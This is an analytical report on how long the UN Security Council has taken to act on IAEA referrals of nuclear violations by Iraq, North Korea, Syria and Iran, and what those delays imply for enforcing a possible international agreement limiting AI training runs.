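# How long the UN Security Council takes to act on a detected violation, and how fast an AI agreement could be broken

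## What has to happen between a detected violation and a Security Council decision?

The international agreements against nuclear and chemical weapons separate inspection from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the equivalent work for chemicals. Neither agency can compel a state to stop a violation. If the state persists, the agency can report it to the United Nations Security Council, a body of fifteen states that can impose sanctions that all UN members must apply.

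Some governments and researchers want something similar for artificial intelligence. In September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, called for an international institution to set AI standards and help verify them, and Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). More than 20 other countries back the proposal, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes escalating penalties. A first breach would lead to mandatory repairs and closer monitoring, a sustained one to loss of certification, and a serious or repeated one to referral to a multilateral enforcement body, modeled on the IAEA's reports to the Council. None of this exists yet. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), published before the Norwegian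 and Finnish appeal, found no political appetite for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI.

An AI agency that relied on the Council would also be limited by the Council's speed. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) above a certain size. Sanctions that arrive after a forbidden run has finished may punish the violator, but the model would already exist. How long the Council takes depends on which part of its fairly long procedure one measures.

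### The chain of steps

The table follows the nuclear route. Its votes and time limits come from the IAEA Statute and the UN Charter, except for the practice on presidential statements.

| Step | Who acts | Vote needed | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | The state | None | None |
| Detection | Inspectors, often with help from foreign intelligence | None | None |
| Inspectors' report | Inspectors to the Director General, who sends it to the Board of Governors | None | "Thereupon", for the Director General |
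| Finding of non-compliance | The Board, 35 states | Majority of those present and voting | None |
| Referral | The Board | Majority of those present and voting | None |
| First Council output | The Security Council, 15 states | Nine votes and no veto for a resolution; agreement of all 15 for a presidential statement | None |
| First binding measure | The Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | None |
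| End of the violation | The state, willingly or under pressure | None | Whatever the Council demands |

Detection is the hardest step to put a date on. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes the process in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Inspectors start from a discrepancy, such as a mismatch between a plant's records and what they saw there. If it involves a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough that a bomb is possible (8 kilograms of plutonium, for instance), they treat it as a possible anomaly and tell the Director General. A state's refusal to give them access also counts as an anomaly. In either case the state first gets a chance to explain itself, which protects innocent states but also gives violators some time. Secret plants are even harder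 to detect, since finding them usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA does not have. A single case can therefore have several plausible detection dates: when a foreign government knew, when the agency began to suspect, and when the agency was sure.

The next steps are the report and the finding. The Director General has some freedom in how to word a report, and UNIDIR recounts that in some cases the IAEA's staff avoided the term "non-compliance" and left that judgement to the Board. The finding is the Board's formal decision that a state has broken its obligations. A quorum is two-thirds of the Board's members, or 24 of the 35. A simple majority of those present and voting is enough for a finding, although the Board can decide by that same majority to require two-thirds for a category of questions.

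No state has a veto on the Board. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, even though Russia and China voted against (Reuters, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Either country could veto a sanctions resolution in the Council.

UNIDIR concludes that in practice the Board has discretion over whether to refer a breach to the Council. Under the Statute the Board "shall report the non-compliance", and Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process as clear and straightforward in theory. But the model agreement under which states accept inspections uses "may" instead of "shall". Of the eight breaches that reached the Board up to 2020, it referred four to the Council for action and two "for information purposes", and did not refer the other two.

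The Board can find a state non-compliant without referring it to the Security Council at the same time. It did both in a single resolution on North Korea in 1993, but almost fifteen months passed between its June 2025 finding against Iran and the separate referral that Reuters reported. Measuring only from the referral leaves out those months.

### The legal routes to the Council

Two provisions of the IAEA Statute can bring a case to the Council. Article XII.C, described above, requires a finding of non-compliance. Article III.B.4 is broader and requires the agency to notify the Council whenever its work raises questions "within the competence of the Security Council", whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The Board used both in its 2005 resolution on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association. An AI agency would probably want a clause like Article III.B.4, so that it could warn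 the Council about a dangerous system while lawyers were still arguing over whether the agreement covered it.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the route for chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, first asks the suspected state to put matters right within a specified time. If the state fails to do so, the Conference, in which all parties to the Convention sit, may restrict or suspend the state's rights, and it may recommend collective measures if the violation could seriously damage the Convention. Under paragraph 4, the Conference must bring the issue to the General Assembly and the Security Council "in cases of particular gravity".

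The required majorities are higher than at the IAEA. Under Article VIII of the Convention, the Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance. The Conference tries for consensus and, failing that, needs two-thirds of those present and voting. At least one AI proposal has copied the Convention's structure. Article III of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The Executive Council would report compliance matters to the Conference.

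Neither route sets a deadline for the Security Council. The IAEA Statute requires the Director General to pass on a report "thereupon" and the accused state to remedy a breach "forthwith", and it lets the Board cut off assistance if the state has not corrected itself "within a reasonable time". These terms apply to the agency or the accused state, and none specifies a number of days. In Article XII of the Convention, the only time limit is the one the Executive Council sets for the suspected state.

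Chapter V of the Charter, which governs the Council's composition and voting, is no stricter. Under Article 24, UN members entrust the Council with peace and security to ensure "prompt and effective action", and Article 28 requires each Council member to keep a representative at headquarters at all times. The Council can therefore meet at very short notice, but it can also take no action on a referral indefinitely without breaching any of these provisions.

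### How the Council decides

Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII gives the Council the power to impose penalties. The Council must first determine that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as trade embargoes, or authorise force. Below, "binding measure" means a decision that states must obey, normally made under Chapter VII.

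Nuclear proliferation cases have gone through that procedure several times, but no breach of an AI agreement has, and some states might dispute that a large computation threatens the peace. When the Council discussed AI in September 2026, many members said that the Council's work should not impinge on other UN agencies, according to IPS Journal.

A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention is not a veto. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* notes that Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with four permanent members abstaining. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains. A single permanent member therefore cannot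 keep a violation off the agenda, but it can block sanctions.

A permanent member accused of breaking an AI agreement could lawfully veto sanctions against itself. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and under one paragraph on regional arrangements. Sanctions fall under Chapter VII, where the requirement does not apply. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) lists the ability of states with a veto to shield themselves or their allies among the weaknesses of the nuclear regime.

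This is close to the central case for AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a pause between the United States and China as its leading example, and both countries hold vetoes. Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria do not, so the historical record overstates how well the Council would respond to a violation by a leading AI power.

The Council can also respond without a resolution, by issuing a presidential statement. All fifteen members must agree to the text, without a vote, and the president then issues it in the Council's name. Any member can block it, including the ten elected members, who have no veto over resolutions. A presidential statement may be the Council's first output on a case, and it may matter politically, but it imposes no measures, such as cutting off money, chips or electricity. A resolution that only urges the state to cooperate imposes none either. The table therefore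 has separate rows for the first Council output and the first binding measure. It also has a row for the end of the violation, because a state can defy a binding measure for years, as North Korea has done.

### Breakout time and the response window

How long a response can take before it is too late depends on the violator. Breakout time is how long a violator needs, after deciding to break a limit, to reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. The response window is the part of the breakout time in which a response to a detected violation can still be effective.

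Suppose a state decides on day 0 to start a forbidden training run and needs 200 days to finish it. Inspectors discover the run on day 80. The breakout time is 200 days, and the response window is the remaining 120 days. If the Council needs 150 days from detection to order a shutdown, the order comes 30 days after the model is complete. Even if the Council needed only 110 days, the 10 days left to carry out the order might be too few to get a data centre switched off against its owner's will.

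Gan, an economist, puts the same test into a formula. A country that has paused its AI development keeps its lead over a rival that secretly continues only if

$$D + \ell < T_{\text{catch}}$$

where $D$ is the delay before anyone detects the cheating, $\ell$ is the delay in carrying out the response, and $T_{\text{catch}}$ is the time the rival needs to catch up. (If the pause is due to end before the response would arrive, the time left in the pause takes the place of $D + \ell$.) He uses "response window" a little differently, for catch-up time minus $\ell$, which is the time available for noticing the violation. Here the window starts at detection, since the Council can do nothing before then. In Gan's model catch-up time also shrinks as a pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power even while they comply. A response that would have been fast enough in the first year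 can be too slow in the third.

### How to count the days

Response time means the time from a stated starting point (detection, finding or referral) to a stated Council action. Each interval below includes both points, because the choice of starting point can change the count by months. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 24 September 2005 and referred it on 4 February 2006, so a count from the finding to any later Council action is 133 days longer than a count from the referral to the same action.

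Cases in which the Council never acted stay in the count as unfinished, with the number of days so far as a minimum. A case also stays unfinished after a veto, since the violator is under no new obligation. Leaving such cases out would make the Council look faster than it is. Suppose the Council answered one referral after 30 days and another after 90, but has not answered a third after 2,000. The two finished cases average 60 days, which would badly mislead a government deciding whether to rely on the Council, because one referral in three has so far produced nothing.

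## How long did the Council take over Iraq, North Korea and the smaller nuclear cases?

Apart from Iran, the IAEA's Board has referred three states to the Security Council for action: Iraq once, North Korea twice and Syria once. The table counts days from each referral. In all four cases the Board made its finding on the day of the referral, so counting from the finding would give the same totals.

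| Case | Referral | First Council output afterwards | First clearly binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 18 July 1991 | Resolution 707, 28 days | Resolution 707, 28 days |
| North Korea, first referral | 1 April 1993 | Presidential statement, 7 days | None before a bilateral deal, 568 days |
| North Korea, second referral | 12 February 2003 | Resolution 1695, 1,249 days | Resolution 1718, 1,340 days |
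| Syria (reactor) | 9 June 2011 | None | None after 5,599 days, as of 7 October 2026 |

The Council acted quickly on Iraq largely because of a war it had authorised a few months earlier, which weakens the Iraqi figure as evidence for an AI agency.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Council imposed broad sanctions within days, in Resolution 661, and early in 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out. On 3 April the Council, acting under Chapter VII, set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, UN Security Council (1991). Iraq had to declare all its nuclear activities and give up anything usable for a weapon. The Council gave the job of inspecting to the IAEA, with help from a new UN Special Commission that dealt with Iraq's other forbidden weapons and could pick extra sites for the nuclear inspectors to visit. UNIDIR points out that this mandate went beyond Iraq's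 ordinary inspection agreement, and that the Council issued it before the Board had ruled on Iraq's compliance, the reverse of the usual order.

The Council also set deadlines for the IAEA, though it has none of its own. It gave the agency 45 days to submit a plan for destroying Iraq's weapons-usable material and 120 days to submit one for long-term monitoring. The IAEA submitted them after 42 and 117 days, going by the dates it gives in *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

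On 18 April, Iraq claimed that it had nothing to declare. The agency queried this the next day, and on 27 April Iraq sent a list of nuclear materials and facilities. Inspectors checked the list in May. During their second visit, from 22 June to 4 July, Iraqi officials kept them out of two sites and removed equipment, some of which the inspectors photographed. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets, and Iraq admitted this on 7 July.

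By then the Council had already reacted. Iraqi soldiers turned the inspectors away on 23 June and again on 25 June, and the Council met on 26 June. On 28 June soldiers blocked the team at another site and fired into the air as inspectors tried to photograph loaded vehicles leaving. In the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), dated the same day, the members condemned Iraq's conduct and announced that a high-level mission, including the head of the IAEA, would leave New York for Baghdad that evening. The Council's first public statement on the obstruction therefore came five days after the first refusal and less than a day after the shooting.

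The formal route was almost as quick. The Director General reported Iraq's non-compliance on 16 July, and the Board made its finding and referred the case on 18 July, 11 days after Iraq's admission. (The list of referrals by Security Council Report cites GOV/2531, which is the draft; the Board adopted the text as GOV/2532.) The draft, also titled *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), was written jointly by the five states with a veto in the Security Council: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

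The Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 707 (1991)* on 15 August, 28 days after the referral and 48 days after the shooting incident. It demanded that Iraq fully disclose its weapons programmes and give inspectors unrestricted access, including by helicopter. Iraq also had to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

The Council seems unlikely to act this quickly in a normal case. In those 28 days it only had to produce a stricter version of orders it had already given. Its members had agreed a year earlier that Iraq threatened the peace, and by August 1991 sanctions, which usually take the most bargaining, were already in force. Iraq had just lost a war and had no protector among the permanent members. The referral also added little to what the Council already knew, because its own mission had returned from Baghdad two weeks before.

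Even so, Iraq did not obey the orders quickly. According to the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, a chronology of the Special Commission's work, on 6 September, 22 days after Resolution 707, Iraq blocked the first team that meant to use helicopters. Later that month Iraqi officials took back documents on nuclear procurement that IAEA inspectors had found. The inspections continued until December 1998, when the inspectors had to withdraw.

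### North Korea's first referral, 1993

In 1985 North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May North Korea declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium that it claimed to have separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

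Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste left over from making it. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should have matching compositions. From July 1992, the results showed that these did not match, as the IAEA recounts in its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The analysis pointed to several operations rather than one. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the Council, which the IAEA (1993) published. There had to be more waste and more plutonium somewhere, but the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

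If July 1992 counts as the date of detection, the agency took roughly nine months to refer the case. It spent most of that time asking for explanations. In September North Korea let two officials look at a building near its reprocessing plant, and they saw a single storey containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction later revealed a floor underneath. Other pictures, from the autumn, showed workers covering what looked like a waste site with earth and planting trees on it. Blix told the Council that waste mattered so much to the inspectors because it is far harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

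The IAEA could have demanded a "special inspection" of both sites straight away, but it had never used that power on an undeclared site. Blix said that an informal visit seemed less dramatic and easier for North Korea to accept. He raised the idea at a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, followed up by cable, and sent a delegation to Pyongyang in January. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected that the agency was relying on information from a third party. Blix formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993.

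The agency moved much faster from then on. On 25 February the Board declared access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board adopted the resolution in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the Resolution* (1993), document GOV/2645. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance, said the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons, and referred both points to the Council. China and Libya voted against the resolution, as The Independent reported at the time, but could not block it.

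The Council first responded with a presidential statement on 8 April, seven days after the referral. It adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May, 40 days after the referral and 91 days after the request for a special inspection. Thirteen members voted for the resolution, and China and Pakistan abstained.

The Council responded in 40 days, about as quickly as in the Iraqi case, if an appeal counts as a response. Resolution 825 contained no penalties. The Council called on North Korea to reconsider leaving the NPT and to honour its inspection agreement, asked Blix to keep talking to the country, and encouraged other states to help find a solution. It did not invoke Chapter VII, set a deadline for inspectors to enter the two sites, or restrict trade, money or travel. It left further action for later "if necessary".

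North Korea suspended its withdrawal in a joint statement with the United States in June, one day before the notice period ran out. The two sites stayed closed.

### The 1994 crisis and the deal that ended it

The Council stayed involved in the case over the following year but did not decide it. In February 1994 North Korea agreed to let inspectors into its seven declared facilities, which averted sanctions for the moment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.–North Korean Missile Diplomacy*. The inspectors arrived on 1 March, but North Korea kept them out of the reprocessing plant, where it separated plutonium. The Board protested on 21 March. vLex's *Completion of inspections urged* records that the Council's president issued a statement on 31 March pressing for the inspections to go ahead and asking the IAEA for another report.

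That spring North Korea began removing the spent fuel from its reactor without letting the IAEA apply its normal checks. The fuel held the evidence of how the reactor had run in earlier years, and so of how much plutonium North Korea could have made. The Council issued another presidential statement on 30 May. On 10 June the Board concluded that North Korea was widening its non-compliance by preventing the IAEA from checking the reactor's history.

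On the same day, 435 days after the referral, the US government announced that it would ask the Council for sanctions. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Phased N. Korea Curbs* (1994) described a plan that would tighten in stages and end in a full embargo, perhaps with a naval blockade. A day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drafts Compromise on N. Korea* (1994), the draft began with limits on scientific and cultural exchanges and left the heavier sanctions for later. US officials had weakened it partly to forestall a Chinese veto. Even after 14 months of refusals, the United States thought these limits were the most it could get through the Council at once.

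The Council never voted on the draft. North Korea withdrew from the IAEA and threatened to expel the inspectors, and former US president Jimmy Carter arrived in Pyongyang the next day. The Carter Center says that the United States and North Korea had no direct means of communication and that some people feared they were heading for war. Carter's visit reopened negotiations, which led to the Agreed Framework, a bilateral deal of 21 October 1994. Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994) reproduces the text.

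Under the deal, North Korea froze its reactor and related plants, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for new reactors with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, of a type less suited to making weapons material. North Korea would return to full compliance only once a "significant portion" of that project was complete. The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (1994) addressed the deal on 4 November.

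The Council imposed no measures in the 568 days between the referral and the deal. It may still have helped, because the prospect of sanctions gave North Korea a reason to bargain, though the threat was weak given the state of the draft. The freeze was a real gain, but the deal postponed the question that the Board had referred to the Council, which was how much plutonium North Korea had already made. In 2002 the two governments were still arguing about when the inspections to settle it should start. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that US officials expected the inspections to take three to four years.

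### North Korea's second referral, 2003

On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that it had confronted North Korea with evidence of a second nuclear programme, a secret one to enrich uranium. The IAEA's Board expressed concern on 29 November. At the end of December North Korea told the agency's inspectors to leave, which ended monitoring of the freeze. In an account published by the Acronym Institute, Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, reported that the agency could no longer verify whether North Korea was diverting nuclear material to weapons.

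The Board first adopted a resolution, on 6 January 2003, that noted ElBaradei's report "with grave concern", according to the text published by the Acronym Institute. Within days North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT after all. On 12 February the Board found it "further in non-compliance" and referred it to the Council (GOV/2003/14). ElBaradei said that North Korea's "chronic non-compliance" had "backed the agency into a corner", according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003).

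The agency took about six weeks from the expulsion of its inspectors, and 119 days from the US announcement, to report the case to the Council. The Council then adopted no resolution on North Korea for 1,249 days. Diplomacy moved outside the UN to the Six-Party Talks, which China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas began later in 2003.

The Council eventually returned to the matter after North Korea launched several ballistic missiles in early July 2006. On 15 July it adopted Resolution 1695, which required states to keep missile technology from reaching North Korea but contained no general sanctions. The resolution did not mention Chapter VII, which left room for dispute over how far it was binding. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October. Five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII, with sanctions on arms, nuclear and missile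 goods, luxury goods and the assets of people and companies involved in the weapons programmes. It also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT and accept inspections.

Resolution 1718 came 1,340 days, or about three years and eight months, after the referral. Even this figure may understate how slow the Council was. Nothing suggests that the sanctions of October 2006 were a response to the referral of February 2003, since the Council acted within days of a nuclear explosion and would presumably have done so without any referral. If North Korea had tested two years later, the delay would probably have been some 700 days longer. Its length depended on when the violator chose to reveal its bomb, and a government that hoped to use the Council to prevent a bomb would have gained nothing from its referral.

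The delay is longer if counted from the first referral. The Board reported North Korea's undeclared plutonium on 1 April 1993, and the first clearly binding measure, Resolution 1718, came 4,944 days later. Treating the two rounds as one case is a matter of judgement, because the freeze interrupted the plutonium programme for eight years. Resolution 1718 did not end the violation. North Korea admitted inspectors to some sites in 2007, but they could not verify any nuclear material, and the last of them left on 16 April 2009. As of 2020, UNIDIR found that North Korea had not complied with the resolution.

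### Reports for information: Romania and Libya

Two further reports reached the Council without any request for action. In May 1992 Romania told the IAEA that its former communist government had secretly carried out small reprocessing experiments in December 1985, and asked for an inspection. The Director General reported the breach to the Board in June. The Board adopted no resolution and had the matter passed to the Council "for information purposes".

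Libya, which had hidden much more, announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its forbidden weapons programmes. It then told the IAEA that it had been working on uranium enrichment for more than a decade. On 10 March 2004, 82 days after the announcement, the Board found Libya in non-compliance, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the case to the Council for information only.

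The Romanian and Libyan cases provide little evidence of how fast the Council can stop a violation, since both governments had already decided to stop. They do show how long a violation can go undetected. The agency did not know about Romania's experiments for over six years or Libya's programme for more than ten, and it learned of both from the states themselves. The response times in the table do not include these years.

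### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Other governments gave the IAEA information that the building had been a nearly finished reactor suited to making plutonium, and the agency gathered further evidence itself. Syria refused for three years to discuss the allegations in any detail. According to *Reporting to the Board of Governors* (Hibbs, 2011), the agency's safeguards department eventually judged it "very likely" that the building had been a reactor. This was the highest rating on a scale the department had recently adopted for rating evidence, similar to those that intelligence analysts use.

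On that basis, the Board found Syria in non-compliance on 9 June 2011 for not telling the agency that it was building the facility, and referred the case to the Council. This was 1,372 days after the bombing. The agency's part of the process alone took longer than North Korea's entire second round, from referral to sanctions. Russia and China, which both hold vetoes in the Council, voted against the referral.

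The Council has adopted neither a resolution nor a presidential statement on the reactor, so the case is still open after more than 15 years. Syria still owed the inspectors an account of what it had built and where the fuel was to come from, and the Council never ordered it to give one. The Council could argue that it had no reactor left to shut down. Some members of the Board may also have expected little from the referral. Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had heard that it was a "dry run" for resolutions against North Korea and Iran.

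## How long did Iran's two referrals take?

Iran is the only state that the IAEA's Board has found in non-compliance at one meeting and referred to the Council at a later one, and the Board has now done this twice. In the table, the days to each referral run from the finding, and the days to each Council action run from the referral.

| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
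| Referral | 4 February 2006, 133 days | 9 September 2026, 454 days |
| First Council output afterwards | Presidential statement, 53 days | None after 72 days, as of 20 November 2026 |
| First binding measure | Resolution 1696, 177 days | None |
| First new sanctions | Resolution 1737, 322 days | None |

The table leaves out the investigation before each finding, which in both cases took longer than everything that has followed.

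### From Natanz to the first finding

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Iran put off a visit by ElBaradei until February 2003, when he saw about 160 finished centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Building the plant in secret was not clearly a breach, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

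The clearer breaches concerned nuclear material. On 6 June 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had imported 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 and processed some of it without telling the agency. That summer inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, which Iran blamed on contaminated second-hand equipment. The Board gave Iran until the end of October to disclose everything. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran, which it had denied. On 10 November ElBaradei reported that Iran had hidden a centrifuge programme for 18 years.

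When the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, it based the finding on breaches that ElBaradei had reported 684 days earlier, in November 2003. The delay was 841 days counting from the June 2003 report, and 1,137 days counting from the announcement about Natanz.

### Why the Board waited

Negotiations with Europe took up much of the time. On 21 October 2003 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and ask for more information. The three governments resisted a referral while the suspension held, and in November 2004 they negotiated a broader suspension in Paris.

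There was also no agreement on what non-compliance meant, since neither the IAEA Statute nor the model inspection agreement defines it. On a narrow reading, a state must have diverted material to weapons, while on a broad reading a serious failure to declare material is enough. ElBaradei's report of November 2003 supported a finding only on the broad reading. It listed many breaches but avoided the word "non-compliance" and said the agency had so far found no evidence linking the breaches to a weapons programme. The US government thought the known facts already justified a finding, but on 26 November 2003 the Board settled for "strongly deploring" the breaches.

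The Board's later decisions did little to clarify the term. In November 2004 it discussed South Korean scientists who had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. It expressed concern but made no finding.

The Board's habit of acting by consensus also made a finding harder. Until August 2005 it adopted all its resolutions on Iran without a vote, so a few reluctant members could keep "non-compliance" out of the text. In September the Board put the finding to a vote, and it passed with 22 in favour, Venezuela against, and 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. To get this result, the European governments had to drop their demand for an immediate referral. The Board postponed deciding when to report to the Council, which led to the 133-day gap.

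### Was it right to wait?

The main argument for waiting is that the suspension worked for a while. Iran fed no uranium into the centrifuges at Natanz for more than two years, and inspectors could confirm this. They also had wider access under the Additional Protocol from December 2003 until February 2006, when Iran withdrew it within days of the referral. An earlier referral might have ended that access sooner. North Korea's reaction to pressure in 1993 also gave the Board reason for caution.

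Waiting also produced better evidence and more support for referral. By September 2005 the agency had concluded that most of the highly enriched particles probably came from imported equipment, as Iran claimed. If the Board had treated them as proof of a hidden enrichment plant in 2003, it would have made an embarrassing mistake. Russia and China abstained on the finding but voted for the referral less than five months later, which made a veto in the Council less likely.

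However, Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator then, later said that Iran had installed equipment at its uranium conversion plant in Isfahan during the talks with the Europeans. A conversion plant makes the gas that centrifuges enrich. When Iran restarted conversion there in August 2005, its programme was more complete than when the talks began.

The delay also made the finding easier to attack as political. Iran had suspended conversion voluntarily, so restarting it under inspection did not break the inspection agreement. Yet the restart prompted the Board to act on breaches it had known about for almost two years. Iran could plausibly say the Board was punishing it for leaving the talks.

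The case for delaying the referral seems stronger than the case for delaying the finding. In principle, the Board could have declared Iran non-compliant in November 2003 and held back the referral while the suspension lasted, much as it did in 2005. But under the Statute's "shall report" rule, a finding would have brought immediate pressure to refer, so members who wanted the talks to continue had a reason to avoid the word "non-compliance". An AI agency with a similar rule would have the same problem when it discovered an undeclared computing cluster. Talks would be worth the time only if inspectors could check that the cluster had stopped running.

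### The Council's first response, 2006

Iran removed the agency's seals at Natanz in January 2006 and resumed enrichment research. On 4 February the Board referred it to the Council in resolution GOV/2006/14, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions.

The first month of delay was deliberate, because the five permanent members had agreed in London on 30 January that the Council should wait for ElBaradei's March report to the Board. The report reached the Council on 8 March, and the members then spent three weeks negotiating a presidential statement without penalties. In the statement, issued on 29 March, they called on Iran to suspend enrichment and asked ElBaradei to report back in 30 days.

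Iran announced on 11 April that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors, and ElBaradei confirmed at the end of the month that Iran had not suspended its work. Britain and France then circulated a draft resolution under Chapter VII, which Russia and China resisted. The permanent members and Germany instead sent Tehran an offer in June that included trade benefits and help with civilian reactors. Iran said it would answer in late August, but the six governments took the matter back to the Council in July without waiting.

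On 31 July, 177 days after the referral, the Council adopted Resolution 1696 under Chapter VII, with only Qatar voting against. It made the suspension mandatory and gave Iran one month to comply. The resolution was fully binding but contained no sanctions. Iran did not comply, and the European governments circulated a sanctions draft in October. During negotiations, Russia secured an exemption for the reactor it was building at Bushehr, and the Council reduced a proposed travel ban to a request that states be vigilant. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737 on 23 December, 145 days after Resolution 1696. The new resolution barred states from supplying Iran with goods useful for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work, and required them to freeze the assets of listed people and companies.

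The 322 days from referral to sanctions are probably a better guide to the Council's normal pace than the Iraqi or North Korean figures, because neither a recent war with Iran nor an Iranian nuclear test pressed the Council to act. The Council spent most of that time giving Iran another chance to comply and keeping Russia and China in agreement, neither of which stopped the enrichment. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council then passed a series of sanctions resolutions, which it suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal.

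### The second finding, and 454 days before the referral

The second case began in 2019, when inspectors detected uranium traces at a site that Iran had never declared as nuclear. They later found more at other undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Iran denies that it has sought nuclear weapons. The Board made its finding on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions.

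According to the Board's own documents, it made this finding in June 2025, a year earlier than Arms Control Today reports. The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), identifies the finding as resolution GOV/2025/38 of 12 June 2025. In that resolution, the Board treated Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities as non-compliance. In June 2026, the Board adopted a demand that Iran declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reports that the referral cites both texts and describes them this way.

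Governments were considering a referral from June 2025, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the finding, and the United States joined in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Diplomacy then took up part of the time, as it had in 2003. On 9 September 2025 Rafael Grossi, now the agency's Director General, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume at all declared facilities. Iran declared it void on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had meanwhile restored the old UN sanctions through the snapback procedure, which probably made a referral seem less urgent. A new war began on 28 February 2026.

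Inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, Iran let them into several undamaged sites until late 2025, then stopped those visits except at Bushehr. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. By an IAEA measure, that is enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms survive at one site but cannot verify this.

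The Board referred the case on 9 September 2026 in resolution GOV/2026/61, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The referral took more than three times as long as the one in 2005 and 2006, and this time the Board did not win over Russia and China, the two permanent members whose votes it needed in the Security Council.

### What the Council has done since September 2026

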